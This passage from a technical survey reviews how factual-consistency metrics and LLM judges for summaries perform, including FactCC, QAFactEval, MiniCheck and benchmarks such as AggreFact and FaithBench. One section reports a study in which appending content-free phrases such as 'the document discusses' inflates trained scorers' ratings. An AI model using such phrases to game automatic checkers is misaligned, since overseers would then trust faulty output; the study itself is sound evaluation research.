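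ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, failed even the sensitivity condition on XSum, where its score rose from 10.61 to 10.92 as non-entity errors accumulated. This may be because negating a verb adds common words such as "not", which many articles contain.

### What the training data teaches

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, tested three entailment models along with DAE, FEQA and FactCC. They applied four changes to six collections of sentences, which gave 24 test sets:

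- Antonyms: a verb or adjective becomes its opposite. All of these sentences are false.
- Numbers: another figure or date from the source replaces the original, or the sentence gains a false "more than", "less than" or "after". Some edits keep the sentence true, such as turning "in 2019" into "two years before 2021".
- Entities: another name replaces the original. In the true versions, a person's full name becomes a part of it.
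- Pruning: the sentence loses a clause or prepositional phrase. Chen and colleagues count all of these sentences as true.

The table gives accuracy on the 503 summary sentences of FactCC's own test set and on altered versions of them. Accuracy is the same as the detection rate for antonyms, but not for numbers and entities, because the number and entity sets mix true and false sentences.

| Metric | Unaltered | Antonyms | Numbers | Entities | Pruning |
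|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (MNLI) | 79.9% | 34.2% | 23.1% | 36.1% | 88.2% |
| RoBERTa (MNLI) | 83.3% | 17.2% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 91.8% |
| ELECTRA (MNLI) | 68.8% | 46.1% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 69.4% |
| DAE | 71.8% | 24.2% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 69.0% |
| FEQA | 77.9% | 29.4% | 42.3% | 50.2% | 69.7% |
| FactCC | 86.1% | 13.0% | 55.2% | 86.6% | 75.1% |

Of the six metrics, FactCC was the best at catching swapped names and numbers, which it was trained on, and the worst at catching antonyms, which its training data lacks. Pagnoni and colleagues had found FactCC the strongest metric on errors within a statement, but that category combines relation errors with name errors, which hides the difference. The weakness also appears in real summaries. FactCC accepted one that said a Japanese court had ordered the restart of two nuclear reactors, when the article said the court had halted plans to restart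 them.

Better training data can fix much of this problem. Chen and colleagues took a reduced version of FactCC's training set and added 34,912 examples made with the four changes. Detection of antonyms rose from 9.0% to 80.5%, and accuracy on the altered numbers rose from 52.2% to 87.0%. The classifier could therefore learn to detect wrong verbs without a change to its design.

For the pruning examples, though, Chen and colleagues assumed that removing a clause doesn't affect whether a sentence is true to its source. If the procedure removed "until she completes an unspecified treatment" from a correct sentence about the extradition, it would label the result as true. They manually checked 50 examples of each change and found more than 90% of the labels correct, so most deletions are harmless. But a classifier trained on the mislabeled deletions learns to accept sentences that have lost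 a condition, an error several metrics already overlook.

### Questions that repeat the error

Question-answering metrics must generate their questions from a summary that may be wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, examined how this affects QuestEval and QAFactEval, using 346 test summaries in which people had marked the wrong words. In one example, the summary mentions collecting matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The article supports the labels but not the 15 years. To check the labels, the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't contain an answer to that question, so the metric marks "matchbox labels", the correct part, as wrong.

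In one set of faulty XSum summaries, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions repeated unsupported content from the summary, compared with 44.8% of QuestEval's, which are shorter. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of correct phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65.4% when the question repeated unsupported content. A much simpler check, which only looked for the summary's nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns in the article, located errors better than both metrics on all three test sets, although it would still accept the reversed Cresswell sale.

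Kamoi and colleagues also tested whether better questions would help. People wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions, but no single length located errors better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Long questions repeat the summary's errors, and short ones can be too vague. For example, one summary reports heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but the article also names Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the question "Where was there heavy rain?" can get a mismatched answer even when the summary is correct. The researchers recommend entailment models instead, arguing that a long question containing almost the whole summary sentence is already close to an entailment test, but with extra steps that can fail.

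These results are less serious for reranking than they seem, because questions can repeat an error only if the summary contains one. A wrongly rejected phrase therefore lowers the score of a summary that deserves a lower score anyway, though the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how many questions happen to include the wrong words. A more serious problem for reranking is that about 26% of the wrong tokens were outside names and noun phrases, so no question had them as its answer.

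### Numbers

The number errors in FactCC's training data are cruder than those summarisers make. Kryściński and colleagues pooled the dates and other numeric values in each article and drew replacements from the pool at random, so a date can replace a sum of money. Such an error may be detectable without reading the article.

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) collected errors from real summaries. In one article, rescuers are searching for victims of a volcanic eruption, and more than a dozen people had died in an earlier eruption in 2014. In the summary, at least 11 people died in the new eruption. Another article describes a fraud victim who lost 5,000, but in the summary hundreds of customers lost more than 100,000. Random swaps could produce an error like the first, but not the second, because the 100,000 total isn't in the passage.

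Zhao and colleagues built HERMAN, a reranker that checks only quantities. They trained it on XSum references, which they treated as verified, and on copies in which they replaced a quantity with another of the same type from the article, so a date could replace only a date. The model reads the article and the summary, labels each quantity as verified or unverified, and gives the summary an overall verification score between 0 and 1. The version that worked best chooses the beam candidate with the highest overall score.

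The "verified" label on the references is doubtful. Fewer than 16% of the XSum test references have quantity tokens that also appear in the article. Some of the rest may express a supported number in different words, but many contain figures that only the journalist knew. HERMAN was therefore trained on many "verified" examples whose numbers the article doesn't support. It correctly classified about 80% of held-out examples made in the same way.

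Reranking BART's candidates with HERMAN raised ROUGE-1 F1, which measures word overlap with the human reference, from 44.57 to 44.79. Choosing the shortest candidate instead raised it to 45.40, so HERMAN's gain is weak evidence of better checking. HERMAN did not simply favor summaries with fewer numbers, as its chosen summaries contained 0.92 quantities on average, compared with 0.89 before reranking and 0.69 for the shortest candidates.

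Three volunteers then compared 37 pairs of original and reranked summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. They were unanimous on 19 pairs, preferring the reranked summary in 12 and the original in seven. If neither method were better, a split at least this favourable to reranking would occur in about 18% of such tests. The other 18 pairs divided evenly. The volunteers had to choose one summary from each pair, but for 21 pairs at least two of them considered both equally unfaithful, so reranking often replaced one wrong number with another.

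HERMAN clearly failed in some examples. It changed the age of a girl killed in a road accident from three, which was correct, to six. In a story about a share price that fell by more than 5%, it replaced "6%" with "7%". In a third case, an insurance tax was due to rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary had premiums rising "by 9%" and the reranked one "by 9.5%". All three volunteers preferred the reranked summary, even though 9.5% is the new tax rate rather than the increase, which is 3.5 percentage points.

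Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, still say that the numerical accuracy of summaries has received limited attention. Their quantity metric accepts a number if it equals one in the source or reference, lies within 5% of it, follows from the source's numbers by arithmetic, or matches as a date. The 5% margin allows reasonable rounding but also small errors. One of the original summaries in the HERMAN study mentions "more than 1,500" cuts to savings rates where the article counts 1,440, a 4.2% difference that the metric would treat as a match. It would also find an exact match for the tax rise "by 9.5%". The metric records the noun phrase that goes with each number, but uses it only to choose among several numerical matches.

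The formula that turns these matches into a score creates another difficulty. It combines five quantities:

QHI = (e^P + e^E) / (e^P + e^E + e^O + e^N + e^L)

E measures the overlap among source, reference and summary, P the overlap between reference and summary, and O the overlap between source and summary. N is the share of the summary's numbers found in neither the source nor the reference, and L is a term for missed content. If all three texts contain the same numbers, QHI is 0.503. If the summary's numbers match the reference but none of them occur in the source, QHI is 0.505. The score therefore doesn't distinguish supported numbers from unsupported ones when the unsupported numbers also appear in the reference. A system in use also has no reference to compare with.

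CHI's three parts, which cover entities, relations and quantities, together had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgements across 16 summarisers. The correlation uses averages over 100 articles, so it measures how well CHI identifies the better summariser, which is easier than choosing the better of two summaries of one article. For financial texts, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a judge prompt that lists ten types of error, including numerical errors and omitted qualifiers. GPT-4.1 judges each summary twice, and the summary is flagged if either verdict is positive.

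There is little evidence on small numeric errors. BUMP counts changed quantities as entity errors, GO FIGURE does not insert them as a separate error type, and the replacements that Chen and colleagues drew from the source are close to the original only by chance. When they examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes on real summary sentences, numbers accounted for 1.3% of the causes, or about two cases. In their example, FactCC wrongly rejected the year 2014 for an event that the article dates to 31 October 2014. None of these tests measures how often a metric detects a figure that is wrong by a few per cent, the kind of error a reader is least likely to notice.

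### Are inserted errors easier to catch?

Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite, that human-written errors are harder to detect. Most metrics had an AUC between 50% and 70% on BUMP, compared with 70% to 84% on a set of machine-written CNN/DM summaries. But this gap may have other causes. The two summaries in a BUMP pair differ by only one edit, while correct and incorrect machine-written summaries can also differ in length, wording and number of mistakes, all of which may help a metric separate them.

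Some metrics appear to detect errors inserted by a program more easily than errors made by a summarization model. Gabriel and colleagues also annotated 250 XSum summaries written by the language model T5. On these, FEQA's correlation with the level of error was 0.04, compared with −1.00 on inserted errors. BERTScore did best, at only −0.17. FEQA's two figures exaggerate the difference, because the one for inserted errors was calculated from averages and the one for T5's errors from individual summaries. The annotations were also uncertain, because three annotators agreed only fairly well on a sample of 30 (Krippendorff's alpha, 0.32) and a single annotator labelled the rest. Still, FEQA showed no sign of detecting natural errors in XSum, despite its result on inserted ones.

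The retrained FactCC allows a cleaner comparison because Chen and colleagues tested it on altered and unaltered versions of the same sentences. After retraining, its detection of inserted antonyms rose by more than 70 percentage points, but its accuracy on the original summary sentences barely changed, from 88.3% to 88.1%. Its accuracy on two other collections of CNN/DM summary sentences rose by one to three points. Some of the inserted antonyms are absurd, such as a "black house" with a south lawn where the president's guests decorate eggs, and a classifier can learn to reject such phrases without learning to compare predicates. Ramprasad and Wallace found a related problem when they used a simple classifier to split summaries into those that could be judged by surface features alone and those that needed closer reading. Every metric they tested did substantially worse on the second group.

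## Do newer metrics and LLM judges catch what older ones missed?

How well a metric performs depends on which summariser made the errors. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine sets of human-labelled summaries, including FRANK, into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the age of the summariser. The old group contains systems such as the pointer-generator network, the middle group contains early transformer models such as BERTSum, and the recent group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives each metric's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so a metric that accepts every summary gets 50%.

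| Metric | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, recent | XSum, old | XSum, middle | XSum, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | – | – | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 51.4% | 56.1% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
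| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 69.2% | 62.6% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 53.6% |

On CNN/DM, every metric did worse on the recent summaries than on the old ones. QAFactEval, the best metric on the old group, lost almost 19 points. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to older summarisers' obvious faults, such as repetition, which metrics can find more easily than BART's subtler errors. About 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries come from old systems, so a single average over the benchmark would mostly measure how well metrics find mistakes that summarisers no longer made. On XSum, QAFactEval did better on the recent group, and most of the other metrics changed little or moved in no clear direction.

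These figures also depend on the score threshold that separates consistent from inconsistent summaries. For the table, Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset and each group of summarisers. When they used one threshold per metric, SummaC-Conv's result on recent CNN/DM summaries fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, while QuestEval's rose from 63.7% to 70.2%, the highest of any metric. A reranker has no threshold, so neither set of results shows which metric would choose best among the candidate summaries for one article.

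AggreFact can't show whether newer metrics are better at catching errors in the links between sentences. Tang and colleagues dropped discourse errors as a category because they are uncommon and most of the nine datasets don't contain them. Theyolded FRANK's coreference errors into the category for wrong noun phrases.

### Summaries written by language models

General language models have since replaced BART and PEGASUS for most summarisation. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the trained scorer of that name, also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. Models wrote nearly all of the claims, and nobody inserted errors into them. Most of the datasets contain statements from Wikipedia or answers to questions, but four consist of summaries. Two of these are the recent groups of AggreFact, and the other two, from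 TofuEval, are language models' summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and meetings (MeetingBank).

| Checker | CNN/DM | XSum | MediaSum | MeetingBank | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 54.3% | 62.1% | 61.3% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1% | 61.5% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 52.4% | 71.4% | 69.2% | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 69.9% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 74.7% |
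| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 72.4% | 66.8% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 76.5% | 71.4% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

MiniCheck's average score came within a point of GPT-4's. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck, compared with $107 with GPT-4.

The gap between MiniCheck and the older metrics on CNN/DM looks larger than it probably is. All the scorers used the midpoint of their range as the threshold, usually 0.5, and a metric that tends to give high scores accepts nearly everything at that threshold. SummaC-ZS reached 63.3% on recent CNN/DM summaries in AggreFact, with a threshold chosen for them, but 51.1% in this comparison. The *MiniCheck* paper reports that choosing thresholds for each dataset gave qualitatively similar results overall, so better calibration doesn't fully explain MiniCheck's advantage.

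MiniCheck's training data avoids a weakness of FactCC's, which contained clumsy false sentences that a classifier could reject without reading the article. One of MiniCheck's two methods for generating data changes the document but not the claim. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes one document that includes all of these sentences and another that omits one of them, leaving the claim unsupported. Since the same claim appears with both labels, the model can't infer the label from the claim's wording and has to combine information from several places in the document. This should help with summary sentences that fuse facts from different parts of the source. However, the method doesn't alter verbs, amounts or connectives in the claims, so it doesn't deliberately target reversed relations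 or slightly wrong numbers.

LLM-AggreFact also gives limited evidence on links between sentences, because each checker receives one claim at a time. The *MiniCheck* paper tested whether context mattered by having GPT-4 rewrite sentences to make sense on their own, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. The rewriting changed a third of the sentences in each TofuEval dataset, but average accuracy stayed the same for the GPT-4 judge and fell by 0.6 points for MiniCheck. The paper suggests that the models guess the missing context fairly well. It's also possible that few labels depend on a wrong reference, in which case a metric could miss such errors and still score well.

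### The first tests of LLM judges

GPT-4's result on this benchmark was much better than the results of LLM judges a year earlier. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 rate FRANK summaries from 1 to 5 and calculated partial correlations with the human scores. The overall Pearson correlations were 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for PaLM-2. BERTScore had reached 0.27 in the original FRANK tests. Fu and colleagues also had each model write a question about the summary and answer it from the article, as QAGS does with separate models, but none of the overall Pearson correlations were positive.

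The direct ratings also correlated poorly with individual error types, with every Pearson correlation between −0.08 and 0.05. GPT-3.5's rank correlations varied far more, from −0.27 for coreference errors to 0.37 for circumstance errors, but this may be an artefact of the five-point scale and many tied ratings.

The prompt may partly explain the failure, since it contained a single example and asked for a rating without any explanation. Later judges also used stronger models. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to give a reason and an error type for every summary sentence. On human-labelled news and dialogue summaries, GPT-4-Turbo reached a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, Llama-3-70B 77.3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 64.0%.

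### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Averages like these include many summaries that are easy to judge. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on difficult ones. Bao, Li and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The benchmark has 660 summaries of 66 short passages. Annotators marked each suspect span as unwanted, benign or questionable. A benign span has no support in the passage, but it agrees with world knowledge or common sense and a reader would accept it.

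The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o reached 56.3% and the best version of MiniCheck 55.0%. These figures are low partly because the summaries were selected using disagreements among five detectors. If three of the five call a summary consistent and two don't, two or three of them must be wrong, so the five could not all do well on these summaries. GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck weren't among the five and still did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over to summaries in general.

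People also found these cases difficult. Annotators working alone sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussing their differences, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 on clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, but agreed much less on the other labels.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares the detectors on four datasets, excluding the benign and questionable cases. RAGTruth contains summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. In this table, every detector received the whole summary at once, and both language models used the same prompt.

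| Detector | AggreFact, recent | RAGTruth | MeetingBank | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

With a different prompt, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 68.8% on FaithBench, the highest result of any detector. The AggreFact column combines CNN/DM and XSum, so some of the accuracy there may come from telling the two datasets apart, as with the raw correlations on FRANK. The RAGTruth and MeetingBank columns are better evidence of progress. On RAGTruth, AlignScore was close to chance, while GPT-4o classified about 85% correctly. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so a current model would probably do better.

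LLM judges also seem to lose no accuracy when they read a whole summary instead of separate claims. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% over the four datasets when it judged complete summaries and 73.0% when it verified lists of claims, although the prompts differed in other ways too. AlignScore did better on separate claims (65.2%) than on complete summaries (58.3%). An LLM judge can therefore keep the connectives and pronouns that splitting removes.

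Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's result on FaithBench to 84.0% with FaithJudge, a method that gives the model other summaries of the same passage with annotators' marks and notes. With nine of these examples, the model caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and accepted 176 of 203 consistent ones. As the number of examples grew, it found more errors and rejected only slightly more consistent summaries. The examples probably help by showing where in a passage summarisers go wrong, which would mean that the unaided judge often misses errors because it doesn't check the right details. A reranker has no such annotations for new articles, so the 84% doesn't show how well it would do on them.

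Even with the annotations, o3-mini accepted 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. Those 50 verdicts are wrong by the definition of factual consistency used here, although many readers wouldn't mind the additions. A candidate with a correct but unsupported date would often pass.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared LLM judges' verdicts on single sentences with the labels of one annotator, who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing those verdicts. Qwen3-32B, an open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. Still, if a judge errs on 10% to 14% of sentences and the errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one sentence in 41% to 54% of five-sentence summaries. One wrong verdict can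 easily decide which of two similar summaries a reranker picks.

### What makes a score rise

A metric can be fairly accurate on a benchmark because its score tracks features that factually consistent summaries usually have. Ramprasad and Wallace examined how much this applies to six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge.

To separate easy summaries from hard ones, they trained a small neural network to predict people's verdicts from surface features alone. The features were the summary's overlap with the source in word pairs and names, the similarity of their sentence encodings, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They then used the network to sort other summaries. When its prediction was reasonably confident, they classed the summary as easy if the prediction was right and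 hard if it was wrong. They classed the rest as medium.

QuestEval and SummaC-Conv already did much worse on the medium summaries than on the easy ones. The three trained scorers and GPT-4o-mini held up better on the medium ones but also struggled on the hard ones. A hard summary may be wrong but share most of its words with the source, like the reversed sale of Aaron Cresswell, or it may be correct but use unfamiliar words. Labelling mistakes may also explain some of the drop. When annotators mislabel a summary, a correct prediction by the network counts as wrong, so mislabelled summaries will collect in the hard group and lower every metric's result.

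Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment is closer to reranking because it compares versions of the same summary. They used summaries that people had found inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways meant to preserve the facts, including paraphrasing, shortening, replacing words with synonyms and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score, and its scores should barely change after the rewrites.

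GPT-4o-mini was the only metric to do both consistently. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. For every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, adding an irrelevant source sentence to an inconsistent summary raised the score disproportionately, often by at least as much as correcting the error. MiniCheck and UniEval also often penalised harmless negations, such as changing "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author did not realise the test was on another day.

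One of the eight rewrites changed the order of the sentences. The prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning, but moving a sentence can change what "they" refers to or which event seems to come first. Ignoring order makes a metric look robust on this rewrite, but also makes it fail on MontageLie, the benchmark of shuffled events. The model may also have introduced a few real errors in the other rewrites, though Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare.

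They then tried to raise scores without adding any information. They extracted the word pairs most typical of the highest-scoring summaries and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses". A second phrase asserted that the summary agreed with the document. Replacing the whole summary with either phrase raised the average scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2. Adding either phrase after the original summary raised them by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. For SummaC-Conv and the trained scorers, the gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by small models and those by GPT-4 or Gemini, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

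The examples that Ramprasad and Wallace chose to print help to explain the effect:

| Metric | Original | Phrase alone | Original with phrase | Mean of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the new score is the average of the scores for the two parts. MiniCheck still scores the original claim, that water has a "structural memory", very low, but the empty phrase scores high and raises the average. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would remove this effect. In the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv examples, the new score is higher than the average, so averaging can't be the only cause.

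Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the metrics may not have been built for summaries altered in this way, but reply that developers present the metrics as suitable for any source and any summary. The objection has some merit for the sentence asserting agreement, which an ordinary summariser would rarely write. It is weaker for "the document discusses", because that phrase came from real summaries. If only one of two candidates contains the phrase, the trained scorers may prefer that candidate for the phrase alone.

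GPT-4o-mini's resistance to this probably comes more from the model than from the prompt. Tang and colleagues used the same prompt template to get scores from 0 to 100 from ChatGPT, which did no better than chance with it on recent CNN/DM summaries in AggreFact. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank to measure how far the judge's own knowledge interferes with its ratings. The dataset pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false versions and provides a document supporting each. The judge rated both claims against both documents. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases when the document supported the true claim, and in 3.1% when the document supported the false one.

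The judge therefore followed the source nearly every time, even when the source contradicted what the judge had learned. But the test used claims that were clearly supported or clearly unsupported. A bias toward what the judge had learned may rarely change the result when the difference is that large, but it could more often decide between two close candidates. News is an obvious place for this to happen, because an article about a new office-holder or a revised figure contradicts what an older model has learned.

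### Progress by type of error

GPT-4-class judges and MiniCheck have improved overall accuracy on summaries by newer models, and GPT-4o-mini is much less sensitive to wording than the trained scorers. It is harder to tell whether these newer methods catch the errors that earlier metrics missed. Katwe and colleagues point out that metrics such as AlignScore and MiniCheck return a single number, so a summary with three wrong names can get the same score as one with three wrong amounts. The accuracy figures for LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench don't separate types of error either.

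For summaries with only one type of error, Tang and colleagues distinguished errors that misuse the source's content from those that add new content, and wrong noun phrases from wrong predicates. About 90% of these CNN/DM summaries came from summarisers older than BART. The table gives detection rates, with the number of summaries in brackets.

| Metric | Noun phrase, misused (183) | Predicate, misused (60) | Noun phrase, new (220) | Predicate, new (129) |
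|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1% | 71.7% | 81.8% | 72.1% |
| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 51.7% | 79.1% | 63.6% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 56.3% | 45.0% | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 65.0% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 67.4% |

On CNN/DM, the early LLM judges offered no clear advantage. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, ChatGPT missed more than half of the predicates that misused the source. On XSum it caught 86% of them, compared with 58% for SummaC-ZS, but it also rejected many consistent summaries. Its balanced accuracy on old XSum summaries was 60.1%, so if it caught about 80% of the inconsistent ones, it accepted only about 40% of the consistent ones.

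Oh and colleagues tested whether a model could also name the type of error in a sentence. They had Llama-3-70B label about 100,000 summaries with verdicts, reasons and error types, then trained the smaller Llama-3-8B on the results. This raised its balanced accuracy on sentences from 57.4% to 73.4%, while training on a smaller set of human labels raised it to 69.8%. The table shows how often it named the right error type. Random guessing among the seven types would be right 14.3% of the time.

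| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 29.0% | 52.5% |
| Relation | 11.9% | 40.5% |
| Circumstance | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Out-of-article | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Discourse link | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Coreference | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| Grammatical | 24.0% | 22.2% |

These aren't detection rates, because a model can flag a sentence correctly but misname the error. Human annotators also often disagree about error types. Still, the pattern matches the history of the older metrics. Training helped most with relation and entity errors, but the model lost what little ability it had on coreference errors. Oh and colleagues attribute that loss to the rarity of such errors in the training data.

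In some settings, false links are not rare. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators checked the summaries for ten types of error. By a strict standard, 70% of the summaries contained false or unsupported content, and 24% contained a mistake about the order of the turns or who had said what. "Wrong linking" is a separate category. In the paper's example, an assistant suggests *Young Sheldon* on Netflix and the person replies that they only have Peacock. The summary says the assistant suggested *Young Sheldon* on Peacock, which falsely connects two names that both appear in the conversation.

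Ramnath and colleagues report that LLM judges found the errors in these summaries only moderately well, and detected false content better when the prompt defined each error type. This is weak evidence of progress on detecting false links between facts, consistent with GPT-4o-mini's average AUC of 64% on MontageLie. A prompt that asks about order and causes might help the judges catch some of the errors they miss. None of these evaluations reports a separate detection rate for small numeric errors, even for the strongest judges.

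## What does selection do to the errors that remain?

A metric that catches some types of error more often than others changes the mix of errors as well as their number. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies systems in which one language model checks another's answers to maths problems, and describes the checking as a selection process that removes the errors the checker can detect and keeps the rest. If we know how often a metric detects each type of error, we can calculate how far the mix shifts.

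### Filtering

Suppose that every incorrect candidate contains exactly one error. Write pᵢ for type i's share of the errors and rᵢ for its detection rate. Among the surviving errors, type i then has the share

sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

A type's share grows whenever the filter catches it less often than it catches errors on average. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration:

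| Error type | Candidates before filtering | Detection rate | Survivors | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-article | 50 | 80% | 10 | 50% | 23% |
| Relation | 30 | 50% | 15 | 30% | 35% |
| Discourse | 20 | 10% | 18 | 20% | 42% |
| Total | 100 | | 43 | | |

The number of errors falls by 57%, but discourse errors go from the rarest type to the most common. If the pool also includes 100 correct candidates and the filter wrongly rejects 20 of them, it accepts 123 candidates, of which 43 are wrong. The error rate therefore falls from 50% to 35%, but discourse errors occur in 15% of the accepted summaries, compared with 10% of the original candidates. That increase depends on assuming that each wrong candidate has only one error. If discourse errors occurred independently of the other types, their rate would be just under 10%.

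The same calculation can be done with the detection rates that Tang and colleagues reported for 592 CNN/DM summaries, each with a single type of error. QAFactEval would let about 202 of these through, and the share with errors that misuse the source's own content would rise from 41% of the 592 summaries to 54% of those that remain. The shift is smaller than in the invented example, but the data include no category for wrong links between sentences, where detection rates are probably lowest.

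Detection rates depend on which model makes the errors, as with AggreFact's older and newer summarisers. Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, used as a checker, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. A stronger checker can help, but in their test on harder problems, one that missed only about 5% of wrong answers rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong.

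Generating more candidates doesn't remove the errors that a filter accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for systems that choose at random among the accepted candidates. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the filter accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p), the probability of a correct output from N candidates is

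P(correct) = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The second factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In the invented example, p is 0.5, τ is 0.8 and f is 0.43. The system outputs a correct summary 40% of the time with one candidate and 64% with four, but no number of candidates can raise this above 65%.

With a single candidate, a filter can reduce the number of correct outputs, because nothing replaces a correct candidate that the filter rejects. Iyengar found this with software agents that fix programming problems. When a language model filtered a single attempt at each problem, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

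### Using more than one checker

A second metric can catch errors that the first misses. The table extends the invented example to several ways of combining checkers, assuming their mistakes are independent. Every checker wrongly rejects 20% of correct summaries. The ordinary checkers have the detection rates given above, while the specialist catches 10% of out-of-article errors, 50% of relation errors and 80% of discourse errors.

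| Arrangement | Surviving errors | Discourse share | Correct summaries accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary checker | 43 | 42% | 80 | 35% |
| Two ordinary checkers, both must accept | 26 | 63% | 64 | 29% |
| Three ordinary checkers, majority vote | 40 | 49% | 90 | 31% |
| One ordinary checker and the specialist, both must accept | 20 | 18% | 64 | 24% |

Adding a second ordinary checker removes more errors but makes the mix of remaining errors more uneven. Each ordinary check lets through 90% of the discourse errors and 20% of the out-of-article ones, so it multiplies the ratio of discourse to out-of-article errors by 4.5. The specialist does better because it is good at catching the discourse errors that the ordinary checker misses.

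Taking a majority vote among checkers lowers the detection rate for the errors they catch least often. If three checkers each independently catch 10% of discourse errors, at least two of them will catch a given error only 2.8% of the time. Voting improves detection only for errors that each checker catches more than half the time.

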